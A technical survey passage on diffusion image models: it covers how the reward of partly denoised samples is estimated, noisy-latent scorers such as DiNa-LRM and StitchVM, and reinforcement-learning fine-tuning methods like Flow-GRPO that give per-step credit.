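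| Steps completed | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Recall of the eventual best image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 35 | 0.258 | 63% | 0.712 |
| 14 of 35 | 0.521 | 76% | 0.863 |
| 21 of 35 | 0.693 | 85% | 0.944 |

After a fifth of the steps, using the previews to compare two images is only moderately better than guessing, but the previews are already useful for discarding the worst images. Fine-tuning the reward model on previews raised the first τ to about 0.41, so part of the error comes from the model's unfamiliarity with blurry images.

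Guimarães and Perona found a similar pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. When they kept the better four of eight candidates a quarter of the way through, the eventual best was among them about 80% of the time. This rose to about 90% when they kept two of four at the halfway point. On the two newer models, each cut lowered the best available ImageReward score by only about 0.01, whereas choosing the best of four finished images instead of taking one raised the score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 1.05 to 1.34.

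Both experiments used deterministic samplers, so each candidate had a fixed outcome. Early scores would predict the outcome less well under a stochastic sampler. Many flow models also take more of their steps at high noise, so the fraction of steps completed is not a direct measure of the noise level.

Scores within a single run need more caution. Savani and colleagues plot preview scores for two runs from the same prompt. One run's score dips at t = 0.86 and the other's at t = 0.71, yet both runs finish with nearly the same PickScore. The dips may reflect mistakes that later steps repaired or errors in scoring blurry images, and the curves alone don't show which.

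The same ambiguity affects *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (2026), which decoded the latent at each of 16 steps and compared the change in reward with a measure of latent change. The two correlated at 0.91 and ranked pairs of steps in the same order 84% of the time. This supports using latent change as a low-compute stand-in for the change in reward, but both could rise because the image is becoming less blurry.

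### Coarse structure comes first

Diffusion models settle broad shapes before fine detail. Savani and colleagues explain this through spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly a pattern varies across an image. Layout corresponds to low frequencies, and edges and texture to high ones. In natural images, power falls with frequency k roughly as 1/|k|^β for some positive β, while Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. At noise level t, the ratio of signal power to noise power is therefore

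SNR_t(k) = ((1 − t)/t)² / |k|^β,

in units where the image and the noise have equal power at k = 1 when t = 0.5. With β = 2, a typical value for photographs, the signal exceeds the noise at frequencies below (1 − t)/t. That limit is 0.25 at t = 0.8 and 4 at t = 0.2, so the recoverable range becomes 16 times as wide. The formula describes images and is only a rough guide to compressed latents.

Experimental results are consistent with this order. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that late steps mostly refine high-frequency detail and leave layout and style largely unchanged. Savani and colleagues found that PickScore changed most at the early steps on 256 GenEval prompts, though some of this change may again come from the image becoming less blurry.

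Early steps therefore determine the most about the final sample but are the hardest to judge, and Kim finds that errors in value gradients also grow with the noise. How much this matters depends on the reward. A blurry preview may already show the number and position of large objects, and Guimarães and Perona found that, at most steps, early ImageReward scores predicted final ones better than early HPS scores did. They expect less benefit from early selection when the reward depends on fine aesthetic detail, which the model adds late. Missing such detail early does less harm if the sampler can still choose between versions of it later. A flaw is harder to deal with when the layout has already made it likely but a preview does not yet show it.

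The table compares the three estimators for one unfinished sample of a latent image model, where m is the number of denoising steps left, N is the number of rollouts and n is the number of lookahead steps.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance for a given z_t | Denoiser calls | Decoder calls | Reward-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the denoised estimate | Jensen gap, plus scoring errors on blurry images; largest at high noise | None | 1, shared with the next step if the sample continues | 1 | 1 |
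| Average over random rollouts | None for the plain value with an exact sampler; too low on average for the soft value | High with few rollouts; falls as 1/N for the plain value | N × m | N | N |
| Few-step deterministic lookahead | Small for a deterministic sampler if n is large enough; can be large if later steps are random | None | n, the first shared with the next step if the sample continues | 1 | 1 |

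## Models trained to score noisy samples

The estimators in the previous section repeat their computation for every state, and even the one that needs the least compute runs a denoiser, a decoder and a reward model. A noisy-state scorer moves most of this work into training. It is a network that takes an unfinished sample z_t, its noise level t and usually the prompt, and outputs a score s(z_t, t) in one pass. Other names for it are latent reward model, value model and critic. Some of these networks estimate the value function, while others only learn to rank samples.

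### Regression on clean rewards

The simplest recipe starts from a clean sample z_0 and an existing reward model, which supplies r(z_0). The training program picks a random noise level, adds noise to get z_t, and adjusts the scorer to minimise

E[(s(z_t, t) − r(z_0))²].

The scorer never sees z_0, and clean samples with quite different rewards could have produced the same z_t. Fix one z_t and let c be the scorer's output there. Since U_t(z_t) is the mean reward given z_t, the expected error splits into two parts:

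E[(c − r(z_0))² | z_t] = (c − U_t(z_t))² + Var[r(z_0) | z_t].

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The variance does not depend on c, so the best output is c = U_t(z_t), the plain value.

In the two-outcome example with rewards of 2 and 0, the state z = 0.8 at t = 0.8 has a target of 2 in 62% of cases and 0 in the rest. The best output is the average target, 1.24, which doesn't match any training example, so even a perfect scorer has an average squared error of 0.94 there. A high training loss at high noise therefore doesn't mean that the scorer is bad.

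The same argument works for the soft value if the targets are exp(r/α). But with α = 0.1, a reward of 0 becomes a target of 1 and a reward of 2 becomes a target of about 485 million. A few high-reward examples would dominate training, which helps explain why *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* found the plain value more stable to learn.

### Dataset images or the generator's own samples

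The scorer learns an average over the clean samples used in training. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* uses existing images, which avoids the need to generate any, and notes that this gives the same optimum as training on the generator's samples if the generator is exact. In practice, a generator does not exactly reproduce any particular collection of images.

Suppose the training set contained +1 four times as often as −1, while the generator produced both equally often. At t = 0.8, a perfectly trained scorer would output 1.74 instead of 1.24 at z = 0.8, and 1.42 instead of 0.76 at z = −0.8. It would still rank the two samples correctly, but both scores would be too high and the difference between them about a third smaller. At t = 0.2 the error disappears, because z_t alone then identifies the clean value. A mismatch between the dataset and the generator does the most harm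 at high noise, where the scorer's output depends more on how often each value appears in its training data.

The prompt raises a similar problem, because the diffusion layers in the stitched model receive an empty prompt during training. The scorer therefore averages over images that fit z_t, whatever their subject, while a generator given the prompt "a red dog" will almost certainly draw a dog.

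Training on the generator's own samples avoids the mismatch but requires a full denoising run per image. The scorer can be trained either on the finished images with noise added again or on states recorded during deterministic runs. A re-noised image has an uncertain outcome, as it would under an exact stochastic sampler, whereas a recorded state has a single outcome, which the scorer learns to predict. If the generator is also being trained, as when a critic learns alongside it in reinforcement learning, new samples are needed as it changes.

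### Learning from preference pairs

Many scorers learn from people's choices between two images instead of numerical rewards. The training program adds noise to both images at the same level t and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

−log σ(s(z_t^w, t) − s(z_t^l, t)),

where z_t^w comes from the preferred image and z_t^l from the rejected one.

Minimizing this loss does not recover the value function, because both images share a prompt and a noise level, and adding any function of the prompt and t to the score leaves the loss unchanged. Scores from different noise levels therefore have no common zero point, so the difference between them does not measure how much a denoising step improved a sample.

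A score difference also represents the log-odds that one noisy state comes from the preferred image, rather than the difference in plain value, or expected reward. Suppose the clean values +1 and −1 have rewards of 2 and 0, so that people prefer +1 with a Bradley–Terry probability of 88%. At t = 0.8, the state z = 0.8 comes from the preferred image in only 59% of comparisons with z = −0.8, if the preference is a coin toss when both clean values are the same. The best score difference for this pair is the log-odds of that probability, 0.38, whereas the plain values differ by 0.49.

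*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* raises a different concern about training on noised pairs, which is that the preferred image may not stay preferable after both images receive the same amount of noise. If an image was preferred for its fine detail despite matching the prompt less well, heavy noise hides the detail but leaves the weaker match visible. Such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, where nearly half of the preferred images had lower aesthetic scores than the rejected ones and about 40% had lower CLIP scores.

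The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the preferred image matched the prompt at least as well on two automatic measures and had an aesthetic score no more than 0.5 below the other image's. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. Under a stricter rule, which also required the preferred image to score higher on aesthetics, the scorer's judgements correlated at 0.49 with differences in aesthetic score and at only 0.10 with differences in CLIP score. Under the looser rule, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.36.

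A scorer can be trained even if the preference order does not hold in every pair once noise is added. With enough data, it learns how often images that look a certain way under noise end up preferred, and the conflicting pairs count toward that frequency. Filtering out those pairs makes the training signal clearer, but it also changes which preferences the scorer learns.

DiNa-LRM, the scorer in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, keeps conflicting pairs and makes the loss expect more mistakes at high noise. It uses the Thurstone model, in which a person's impression of each image is its score plus a Gaussian error. With the paper's settings, the probability that the preferred image wins is

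P = Φ((s_w − s_l) / √(2(2t² + 0.01))),

where s_w and s_l are the two scores and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score difference of 1 means near certainty at t = 0 but a probability of only 73% at t = 0.8. The loss is 1 − √P, which never exceeds 1, so a pair that noise has made impossible to judge cannot dominate the training. Compared with a constant error variance, this raised accuracy on HPSv2's test data, HPDv2, from 78.7% to 82.1%, and the average over four benchmarks from 70.7% to 71.5%. It also makes the scale of the scores depend on t.

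During training, DiNa-LRM adds the same noise array to both images, which makes the task easier than comparing candidates in a sampler. The two noisy latents differ by exactly (1 − t) times the difference between the clean ones. In the extreme case of a scorer that is linear in the latent, the noise would cancel out of every comparison, whereas the noise in a sampler would not cancel because it differs between candidates.

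### Scorers built on diffusion features

A pretrained diffusion model already extracts information from noisy latents at every noise level and relates it to a prompt. Several scorers therefore reuse the model's internal activations and add a small network, called a head, that converts these activations into a score.

The Latent Reward Model (LRM), from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, is an early model trained to score noisy samples, built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It averages the denoiser's activations over the image, projects them to a vector, and takes the dot product with a vector for the prompt, much as CLIP does. Because the raw activations reflected the prompt only weakly, LRM also runs the denoiser with an empty prompt and amplifies the difference between the two results. This made the scores reflect the image's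 match to the prompt more and its aesthetics less.

DiNa-LRM uses the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its head takes image and text activations from several layers, adjusts them for the noise level, and uses a small set of learned queries to gather the relevant information. DiNa-LRM also fine-tunes the diffusion model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Freezing the diffusion model instead lowered average accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.3%, so most of the useful information was already in the pretrained activations.

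DiNa-LRM scored finished images most accurately when the researchers first added noise to them. Accuracy peaked for t between 0.3 and 0.7 and was lower at t = 0, perhaps because the diffusion model's activations are most informative at intermediate noise. The 71.5% above is for t = 0.4. Combining activations from three noise levels raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3.

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adds a convolutional head and trains the whole network with the Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting Diffusion-based Reward Model chose the preferred image in 74.0% of pairs from HPDv3, the test data for HPSv3. The 7-billion-parameter version of HPSv3 reached 76.9%, and the 2-billion-parameter version, which is about the size of DRM, reached 66.3%.

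Zhang and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights to test whether the pretraining matters. At 256×256 resolution, the pretrained version reached 71.9% on HPDv3 after one epoch, while the randomly initialized version reached 59.3% after one epoch and 63.0% after three. This is good evidence that learning to generate images helps a network to judge them. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure the scoring of noisy latents, which is what distinguishes DRM from an ordinary reward model.

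### Adapting existing reward models

The alternative is to start from a network that already scores clean images well and train it on noisy ones. *GLIDE* (2021), an early text-to-image system, did this by training a CLIP model on noised 64×64 images. The hypothesis was that ordinary CLIP guided diffusion poorly because its training data had not included noisy or blurry images. Guidance with the noise-trained model, followed by upsampling, produced images at least as good as those from a popular program that combined ordinary CLIP with many hand-made corrections.

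NoisyCLIP, from *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025), is trained to score how well noisy latents match a prompt. The researchers generated four images per prompt and ranked the finished images with VQAScore, a separate measure of prompt match. NoisyCLIP's average scores separated the eventual top-ranked image from the other three by latent 20, while ordinary CLIP's did so only by latent 40. Averages over many prompts can separate well before the scorer is reliable for any one prompt, so this result does not show how likely NoisyCLIP is to pick the best image in a single run.

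StitchVM, the method in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, combines the two approaches. It joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which can process noisy latents, to the later layers of a reward model, which can score images. The difficulty is finding where the diffusion model's activations can replace the reward model's.

The researchers look for it with a linear fit. They take 200 images, run the noisy latent of each through the first i blocks of the diffusion model to get activations a_i(z_t), and run the clean image through the early blocks of the reward model to get the activations h_j(z_0) that enter block j. For every pair (i, j), ordinary least squares finds the matrix W that minimises

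E‖W a_i(z_t) − h_j(z_0)‖².

The pair with the smallest error becomes the join. This search takes about one GPU-hour or less because the solution has a closed form.

A poor fit reliably predicts a bad join. In a test with CLIP, joining after its early blocks reduced the accuracy of matching images with captions from about 49% to below 5%, and further training could not recover the loss. The fit is less useful for choosing among good joins. The pair selected by fit reached 48.3%, while the best pair reached 49.7%.

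The matrix W then becomes the first part of a small connecting layer. Further training adjusts this layer and the rest of the reward model's image network, with the diffusion layers frozen. This training needs no preference labels, because the original reward model's response to the clean image serves as the target. For HPSv3, which passes an image through a vision network into a language model, the researchers trained only the vision network, without needing to run the language model.

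The paper presents this training as regression on the reward, but in practice its models mainly learn to match internal features. This changes what they compute. HPSv2's score is proportional to the dot product of an image vector e and a prompt vector q, both of length 1. If the stitched model also outputs a vector of length 1, the closest match on average is E[e | z_t] divided by its own length. The resulting score is

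E[e · q | z_t] / ‖E[e | z_t]‖.

The numerator is the plain value, up to a constant. The denominator falls below 1 when the outcome is uncertain, which inflates positive scores. With two equally likely outcomes whose image vectors are at right angles, the score is 41% too high. This calculation leaves out a second loss term, which matches features at each image position. With HPSv3, the language model scores averaged features, which creates another form of the Jensen gap described in the previous section. Averaged features may be much less misleading than blurry images, but the result is still not exactly a value.

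### Registers that read a frozen generator

Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, leave the generator unchanged. They use a diffusion transformer, which represents the noisy latent and the prompt as sequences of vectors called tokens. In each block, attention combines information across tokens. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to compute a weighted average of their values.

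The researchers add 32 learned tokens, called registers, which collect information from the image and text tokens in the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The image and text tokens do not attend to the registers, so their activations, and hence the predicted velocity, do not change. The registers reuse each block's frozen keys and values, and only their queries need new weights. A small head then combines the registers with pooled activations from three of the blocks and outputs one score for each reward.

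Removing the registers and using a head on the pooled activations alone lowered average accuracy from 68.3% to 64.3%. The training pairs were ranked by HPSv3 and ImageReward instead of by people, and the loss is DiNa-LRM's, again with shared noise. A register score therefore predicts how those two models would rank images, including their errors.

### What training costs

| Scorer | Training data | Reported training effort |
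|---|---|---|
| LRM | 168,539 human preference pairs | 15 A100 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 52 on SDXL |
| DiNa-LRM | About 0.8 million human preference pairs | One epoch on 8 GPUs |
| DRM | 1.4 million human preference pairs | One epoch on 64 H20 GPUs |
| StitchVM | Unlabelled images | 7 to 10 GH200 GPU-hours at 512×512, 24 to 32 at 1024×1024 |
| Latent Reward Registers | 30,652 prompts with four images each, ranked by reward models | Three epochs; 147.6 million trainable parameters |

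The StitchVM hours include the search for the join and cover the aesthetic score, CLIP and HPSv2, but not HPSv3. They are low partly because they leave out the reward model's training, which takes far more compute. The LRM hours are for a different GPU, so the figures can only be compared roughly. Even so, 10 GPU-hours is less than a tenth of what existing fine-tuning methods took in the same paper.

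A scorer that reads latents works only in the latent space it was trained on. LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was useful for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same encoder, but not for SDXL, which has a different one. Stitching also requires the reward to be a neural network with layers to cut. If the reward is a molecular simulation, a developer would have to train the scorer by regression on the simulation's outputs or first train a network to imitate the simulation.

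### Accuracy by noise level

The usual test measures accuracy on image pairs, as for ordinary reward models, but adds noise to both images first. The table shows results on HPDv2 from *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*. Every stitched or diffusion-based model uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, except the one in the last row, which has no diffusion layers and feeds the noisy latent directly into the reward model's layers. The column for clean images gives the accuracy of the original reward model.

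| Scorer | Clean images | t = 0.1 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched HPSv3 | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 80.9% | 75.7% |
| Stitched HPSv2 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 80.9% | 78.9% | 74.7% |
| DiNa-LRM | – | 81.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| HPSv2 without diffusion layers | 83.3% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 62.8% |

The stitched HPSv3 loses only one percentage point of accuracy to noise up to t = 0.5. At t = 0.9 its accuracy is 75.7%, and its advantage over guessing has shrunk by more than a quarter. On ImageReward's data, where people's choices are harder to predict, the advantage almost halves, as accuracy falls from 67.8% to 59.7%. The last row suggests that diffusion features matter most at high noise, since HPSv2's accuracy without them is 2 points lower at t = 0.1 and 12 points lower at t = 0.9.

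How much noise a scoring model can tolerate depends on the task. Stitched CLIP found the right caption for an image in a large test set 56.8% of the time at t = 0.1, 32.5% at t = 0.75 and 3.7% at t = 0.9. A version of NoisyCLIP that the same researchers trained on the LAION-400M dataset scored 46.1%, 6.1% and 2.1% at the same values of t. A latent at t = 0.9 may still contain enough information to predict which of two images people would prefer, but rarely enough to identify one caption among thousands.

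High accuracy under noise can also come from the test itself. The researchers stitched UnifiedReward, a model that compares two written answers to a question about an image. The accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter version fell only from 84.4% on clean images to 79.3% at t = 0.9, where little of the image is left. This may be because the language model can often pick the better answer from the text alone.

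Feng and colleagues compared scorers at t = 0.8 on 54,170 pairs from four benchmarks. The last row gives HPSv3's accuracy on clean images for reference.

| Scorer | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM on SDXL | 58.1% | 66.5% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Registers, sum of both scores | 63.1% | 78.1% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
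| HPSv3 on clean images | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 74.8% |

The registers lead DiNa-LRM by 1.8 points on average, although DiNa-LRM is slightly ahead on HPDv2. Some of the lead comes from adding two scores; the registers' HPSv3 score alone averages 67.9%. LRM does badly on these benchmarks, but it was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which is not among the four, and on images from older generators.

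Registers and stitching are hard to compare because their results are for different values of t and the experiments used different generators. On HPDv2, the registers' 78.1% at t = 0.8 lies between the stitched HPSv3's 80.9% at t = 0.75 and 75.7% at t = 0.9. The registers' result also falls between those of the stitched HPSv3 on ImageReward's data. The choice between the methods may depend more on whether a suitable reward model exists to stitch and whether the scorer has to share computation with the generator.

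### From ranking accuracy to value

In a benchmark, each noisy latent has the label of the image it was made from, but a sampler needs a prediction of what its own generator will produce from that latent. Suppose a generator usually draws hands badly, while the images in the test set show them correctly. At t = 0.8, a scorer may be right to predict good hands for a noised dataset image, but wrong to predict them for every state the generator reaches. Measuring pairwise accuracy on noised dataset images would not reveal this error.

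The pairs may also be too easy. Benchmark images for the same prompt can come from different generators and differ greatly in quality. But a sampler often chooses between candidates that share a parent from one step earlier, and a scorer that ranks about 80% of benchmark pairs correctly could do little better than chance on these. NoisyCLIP's test with four images per prompt is closer to this situation because it used states from real denoising runs, though the four runs did not share a parent.

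A scorer can rank samples perfectly and still give them the wrong values. Doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but squares the ratios between particle weights. In the earlier example, the ratio of 1.46 between the two states would become 2.13, and a sampler would copy the better state too often. Feng and colleagues say that their score preserves the reward model's ranking but is not a calibrated reward. For 800 images, the rank correlation between the registers' scores and the original reward models' scores was between 0.76 and 0.83. It was about the same at t = 0.2 as at t = 0.8, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the scorer rather than from information hidden by noise.

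A scorer's gradients need to be checked separately, because a scorer that ranks dataset images correctly can still steer guidance towards latents that no real image would produce. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports that long optimisation against DiNa-LRM could add unrelated objects or change the style, and warns that a score computed on latents may not reflect flaws that appear only in pixels.

One could test a value more directly by taking states from the generator's own runs, finishing each one many times, and comparing the mean reward with the score at each noise level. These rollouts take too much compute to run at every sampling step, but a test needs them only once. With 100 states, 25 rollouts per state and 32 steps left in each, the test would take 80,000 denoiser calls, as many as generating 2,000 images.

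## Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and credit for each step

Reinforcement learning changes a diffusion model's weights using scores of the model's own samples. It does not need the gradient of the reward, so an object detector or a program that reads text in images can supply the score. But the score arrives only after the last denoising step, which makes it hard to tell how much each step contributed. Estimates of an unfinished sample's value can help solve this credit-assignment problem.

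### Denoising as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and eventually receives a reward. DDPO, the method in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), fits stochastic denoising into this scheme:

- The state is the prompt c, the noise level t and the unfinished sample z_t.
- The action is the next, less noisy sample z_s, which then becomes part of the next state.
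- The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the model's own denoising step p_θ(z_s | z_t, c), where θ stands for the weights.
- The reward is zero until the sample is finished, and then it is r(z_0, c).

Computing the probability of a finished image would mean adding up all the paths that lead to it. The probability of a single path is easy to compute, because each stochastic step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, and the path's probability is the product over its steps. This is enough to find how the expected reward changes with the weights. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the average reward is the average of the reward times the gradient of the path's log-probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on θ. The result is the policy gradient, which *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion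 Models for RLHF* (2025) gives for DDPO as

∇_θ E[r(z_0, c)] = E[r(z_0, c) Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(z_s | z_t, c)],

where the sum runs over the denoising steps. For a Gaussian step with mean μ_θ and variance σ², the gradient of the log-probability is (z_s − μ_θ)/σ² times the gradient of μ_θ. A positive reward therefore pulls the mean towards the sample that the step happened to draw, and a negative reward pushes it away.

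This estimate is valid only for samples from the current weights, so the basic version of DDPO makes one update and then must generate new images. A second version multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the images. This allows several updates per batch, and clipping the ratio keeps them small.

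*DPOK* (2023) adds a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. To limit the KL divergence between the two models' finished images, it penalizes the sum of the KL divergences between their individual denoising steps, which is never smaller. *DLPO* (2024), which adapts these methods to speech, also tests a version that puts the penalty inside the reward. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both DDPO and DPOK as unstable on sets of about 100 prompts or more.

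### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) was developed for training language models. It scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue and colleagues) adapted GRPO to flow models.

A flow model normally samples deterministically, which leaves no step probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the usual update with a random one:

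z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ [v + (σ_t²/(2t)) ε̂] + σ_t √Δ ε.

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and ε̂ = z_t + (1 − t)v is the model's estimate of the noise already in z_t. The ε̂ term removes extra old noise to compensate for the new noise. The noise strength is σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7 by default.

With this sampler, the model generates a group of G images for each prompt, where G is typically 24. Each image gets only 10 denoising steps during training, although the finished model uses 40. The 10-step images are rougher but still good enough to compare with one another, and each takes a quarter of the computation.

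The training program then scores the finished images and computes an advantage for each one:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one of four images passes a test and the others fail, the passing image has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Comparing images within a prompt also prevents easy prompts from dominating the update just because their scores are high.

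For image i and a step from z_t to z_s, let ρ be the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Training maximises the average, over images and steps, of

min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A_i) − β KL,

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ. If the advantage is positive, the first term stops growing once ρ passes 1 + δ, so the update has no reason to raise that step's probability further. If it is negative, the same happens below 1 − δ. The KL term compares the new step with the pretrained one. Both are Gaussians with the same variance, so it has a simple form:

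KL = (Δ/2) (1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t))² ‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

It is a weighted squared difference between the new velocity v_θ and the pretrained velocity v_ref, and β sets its price.

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering requested text from 59% to 92%. The GenEval detector supplied both the reward and the test score, and the training prompts came from the benchmark's templates, with the test prompts removed. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can optimise a score that a program can check, but weaker evidence that the model follows prompts better in general.

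DanceGRPO uses nearly the same update but omits the KL penalty by default and trains on only some of the steps in each run. It starts every image in a group from the same noise, because different starting noises led to instability and reward hacking in video. With several reward models, it normalises each model's scores separately and then adds the advantages, so that no reward dominates because of its scale. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xue and colleagues raised the average score on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297. On the video generator HunyuanVideo, a motion-quality score rose from 1.37 to 3.85.

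### The same score for every step

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the advantage A_i does not depend on t. Every step of a run therefore receives the same credit. Savani and colleagues object that this rewards mistakes that later steps corrected.

In the two-outcome example, the rewards are 2 and 0, and the average reward is 1. A run that reaches z = −0.8 at t = 0.8 has moved in the wrong direction, but 38% of such runs still end at +1 and receive the reward of 2. Subtracting the average gives these runs a credit of +1, even for the bad early move, and gives the other 62% a credit of −1. The mean credit is −0.24, which has the right sign and size because the plain value at that point is 0.76, or 0.24 below the average.

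Uniform credit is therefore correct on average but very noisy. The mean credit would fall two standard errors below zero only after about 60 runs through this state. If the exact plain values were known, every run could receive the credit U_s(z_s) − U_t(z_t), and the bad move would get −0.24 each time. Crediting individual steps mainly reduces the number of samples needed for learning.

### Crediting each step with its gain

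Savani and colleagues' Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and Deng and colleagues' DenseGRPO both estimate the reward at every state of a run and credit each step with the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimates in a three-step run are 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, where the last is the finished image's actual score. The table shows the credit before normalisation under three rules.

| Step | Estimate before and after | Final score for all steps | Gain of this step | Final score minus estimate before |
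|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 → 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The gains add up to 0.7, the final score minus the starting estimate. Only the gain rule penalises the second step.

DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO both use deterministic lookahead for these estimates, and DenseGRPO runs all the remaining steps. DenseGRPO normalises the gains of different runs separately at each step, which gives every step equal influence. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO pools the gains from all steps before normalising, so early steps, whose gains are usually larger, have more influence on the update. When Savani and colleagues tried both versions, training was faster with pooling, but the final rewards were similar.

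Scoring each step by its gain can misassign credit when an intermediate estimate is wrong, a risk that a uniform score does not carry. Suppose the preview estimated at 0.7 was overrated and its true value was 0.4. The correct gains would then be +0.2, +0.1 and +0.4. The error adds 0.3 to the first step's gain and subtracts 0.3 from the second's, making the second step look harmful. The total is still 0.7, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

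When Deng and colleagues used one-step previews as the estimates, DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO, which needs no estimates. Completing the samples fully gave the best results but increased the compute for 20 training steps from 11 to 19 GPU-hours. Savani and colleagues found little difference between two, five and eight completion steps.

Deng and colleagues also used the gains to adjust the sampler. With a = 0.7, almost every run lost estimated reward at one of the late steps. GRPO would still have given positive advantages to the runs that lost least, although none had improved. DenseGRPO therefore sets the noise separately for each step, increasing it while gains and losses are about equally common and reducing it otherwise.

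Savani and colleagues address a related problem, which is that Flow-GRPO's random sampler produces visibly noisy images that reward models may misjudge. Their alternative is

z_{t−Δ} = (1 − t + Δ) ẑ_0 + √((t − Δ)² − σ_t²) ε̂ + σ_t ε.

Here fresh noise replaces part of the estimated noise, so that the total has the right variance if ε̂ has variance 1. This improved both Flow-GRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

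A step may also matter because of its effect on later steps. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, look for turning points, where the estimated reward stops moving against the run's overall trend and starts moving with it. Their method, TP-GRPO, credits a turning point with the final score minus the estimate before that step, and credits most other steps with the change in the estimate over the step. The first step counts as a turning point if the estimate moves in the direction of the overall trend during that step. In the example, the first step would receive +0.7 instead of +0.5.

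A deterministic completion is a single outcome, and its reward can be far from the average reward of the possible random completions. Tong and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as an average over those completions.

### How much the gains help

Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and tested it on GenEval. They ran the experiment with and without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the denoiser both with the prompt and without it, then amplifies the difference. Flow-GRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO both scored 0.60 without guidance. With guidance, Flow-GRPO scored 0.68 and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71.

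The clearer benefit of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO was speed. With PickScore, it spent 24.4 seconds per iteration on generation, compared with 13.7 for Flow-GRPO, but it needed so many fewer iterations that it reached the same reward in 20% to 40% less time. It also remained stable in two experiments in which Flow-GRPO diverged. In a longer run of 400 GPU-hours with GenEval as the reward, it reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO's best result is 0.95, so this comparison shows how quickly the methods learn, not the highest score each can reach.

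The next table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in which the training reward was also the test score. The branching method TempFlow-GRPO and the latent critic appear later in this section.

| Method | GenEval: GRPO → method | PickScore: GRPO → method |
|---|---|---|
| DenseGRPO | 0.95 → 0.97 | 23.31 → 24.64 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 0.967 → 0.970 | 24.02 → 24.45 |
| TP-GRPO, two versions | 0.967 → 0.971 and 0.973 | 24.02 → 24.73 and 24.67 |
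| Latent critic | 0.962 → 0.976 | 0.230 → 0.232, on a different scale |

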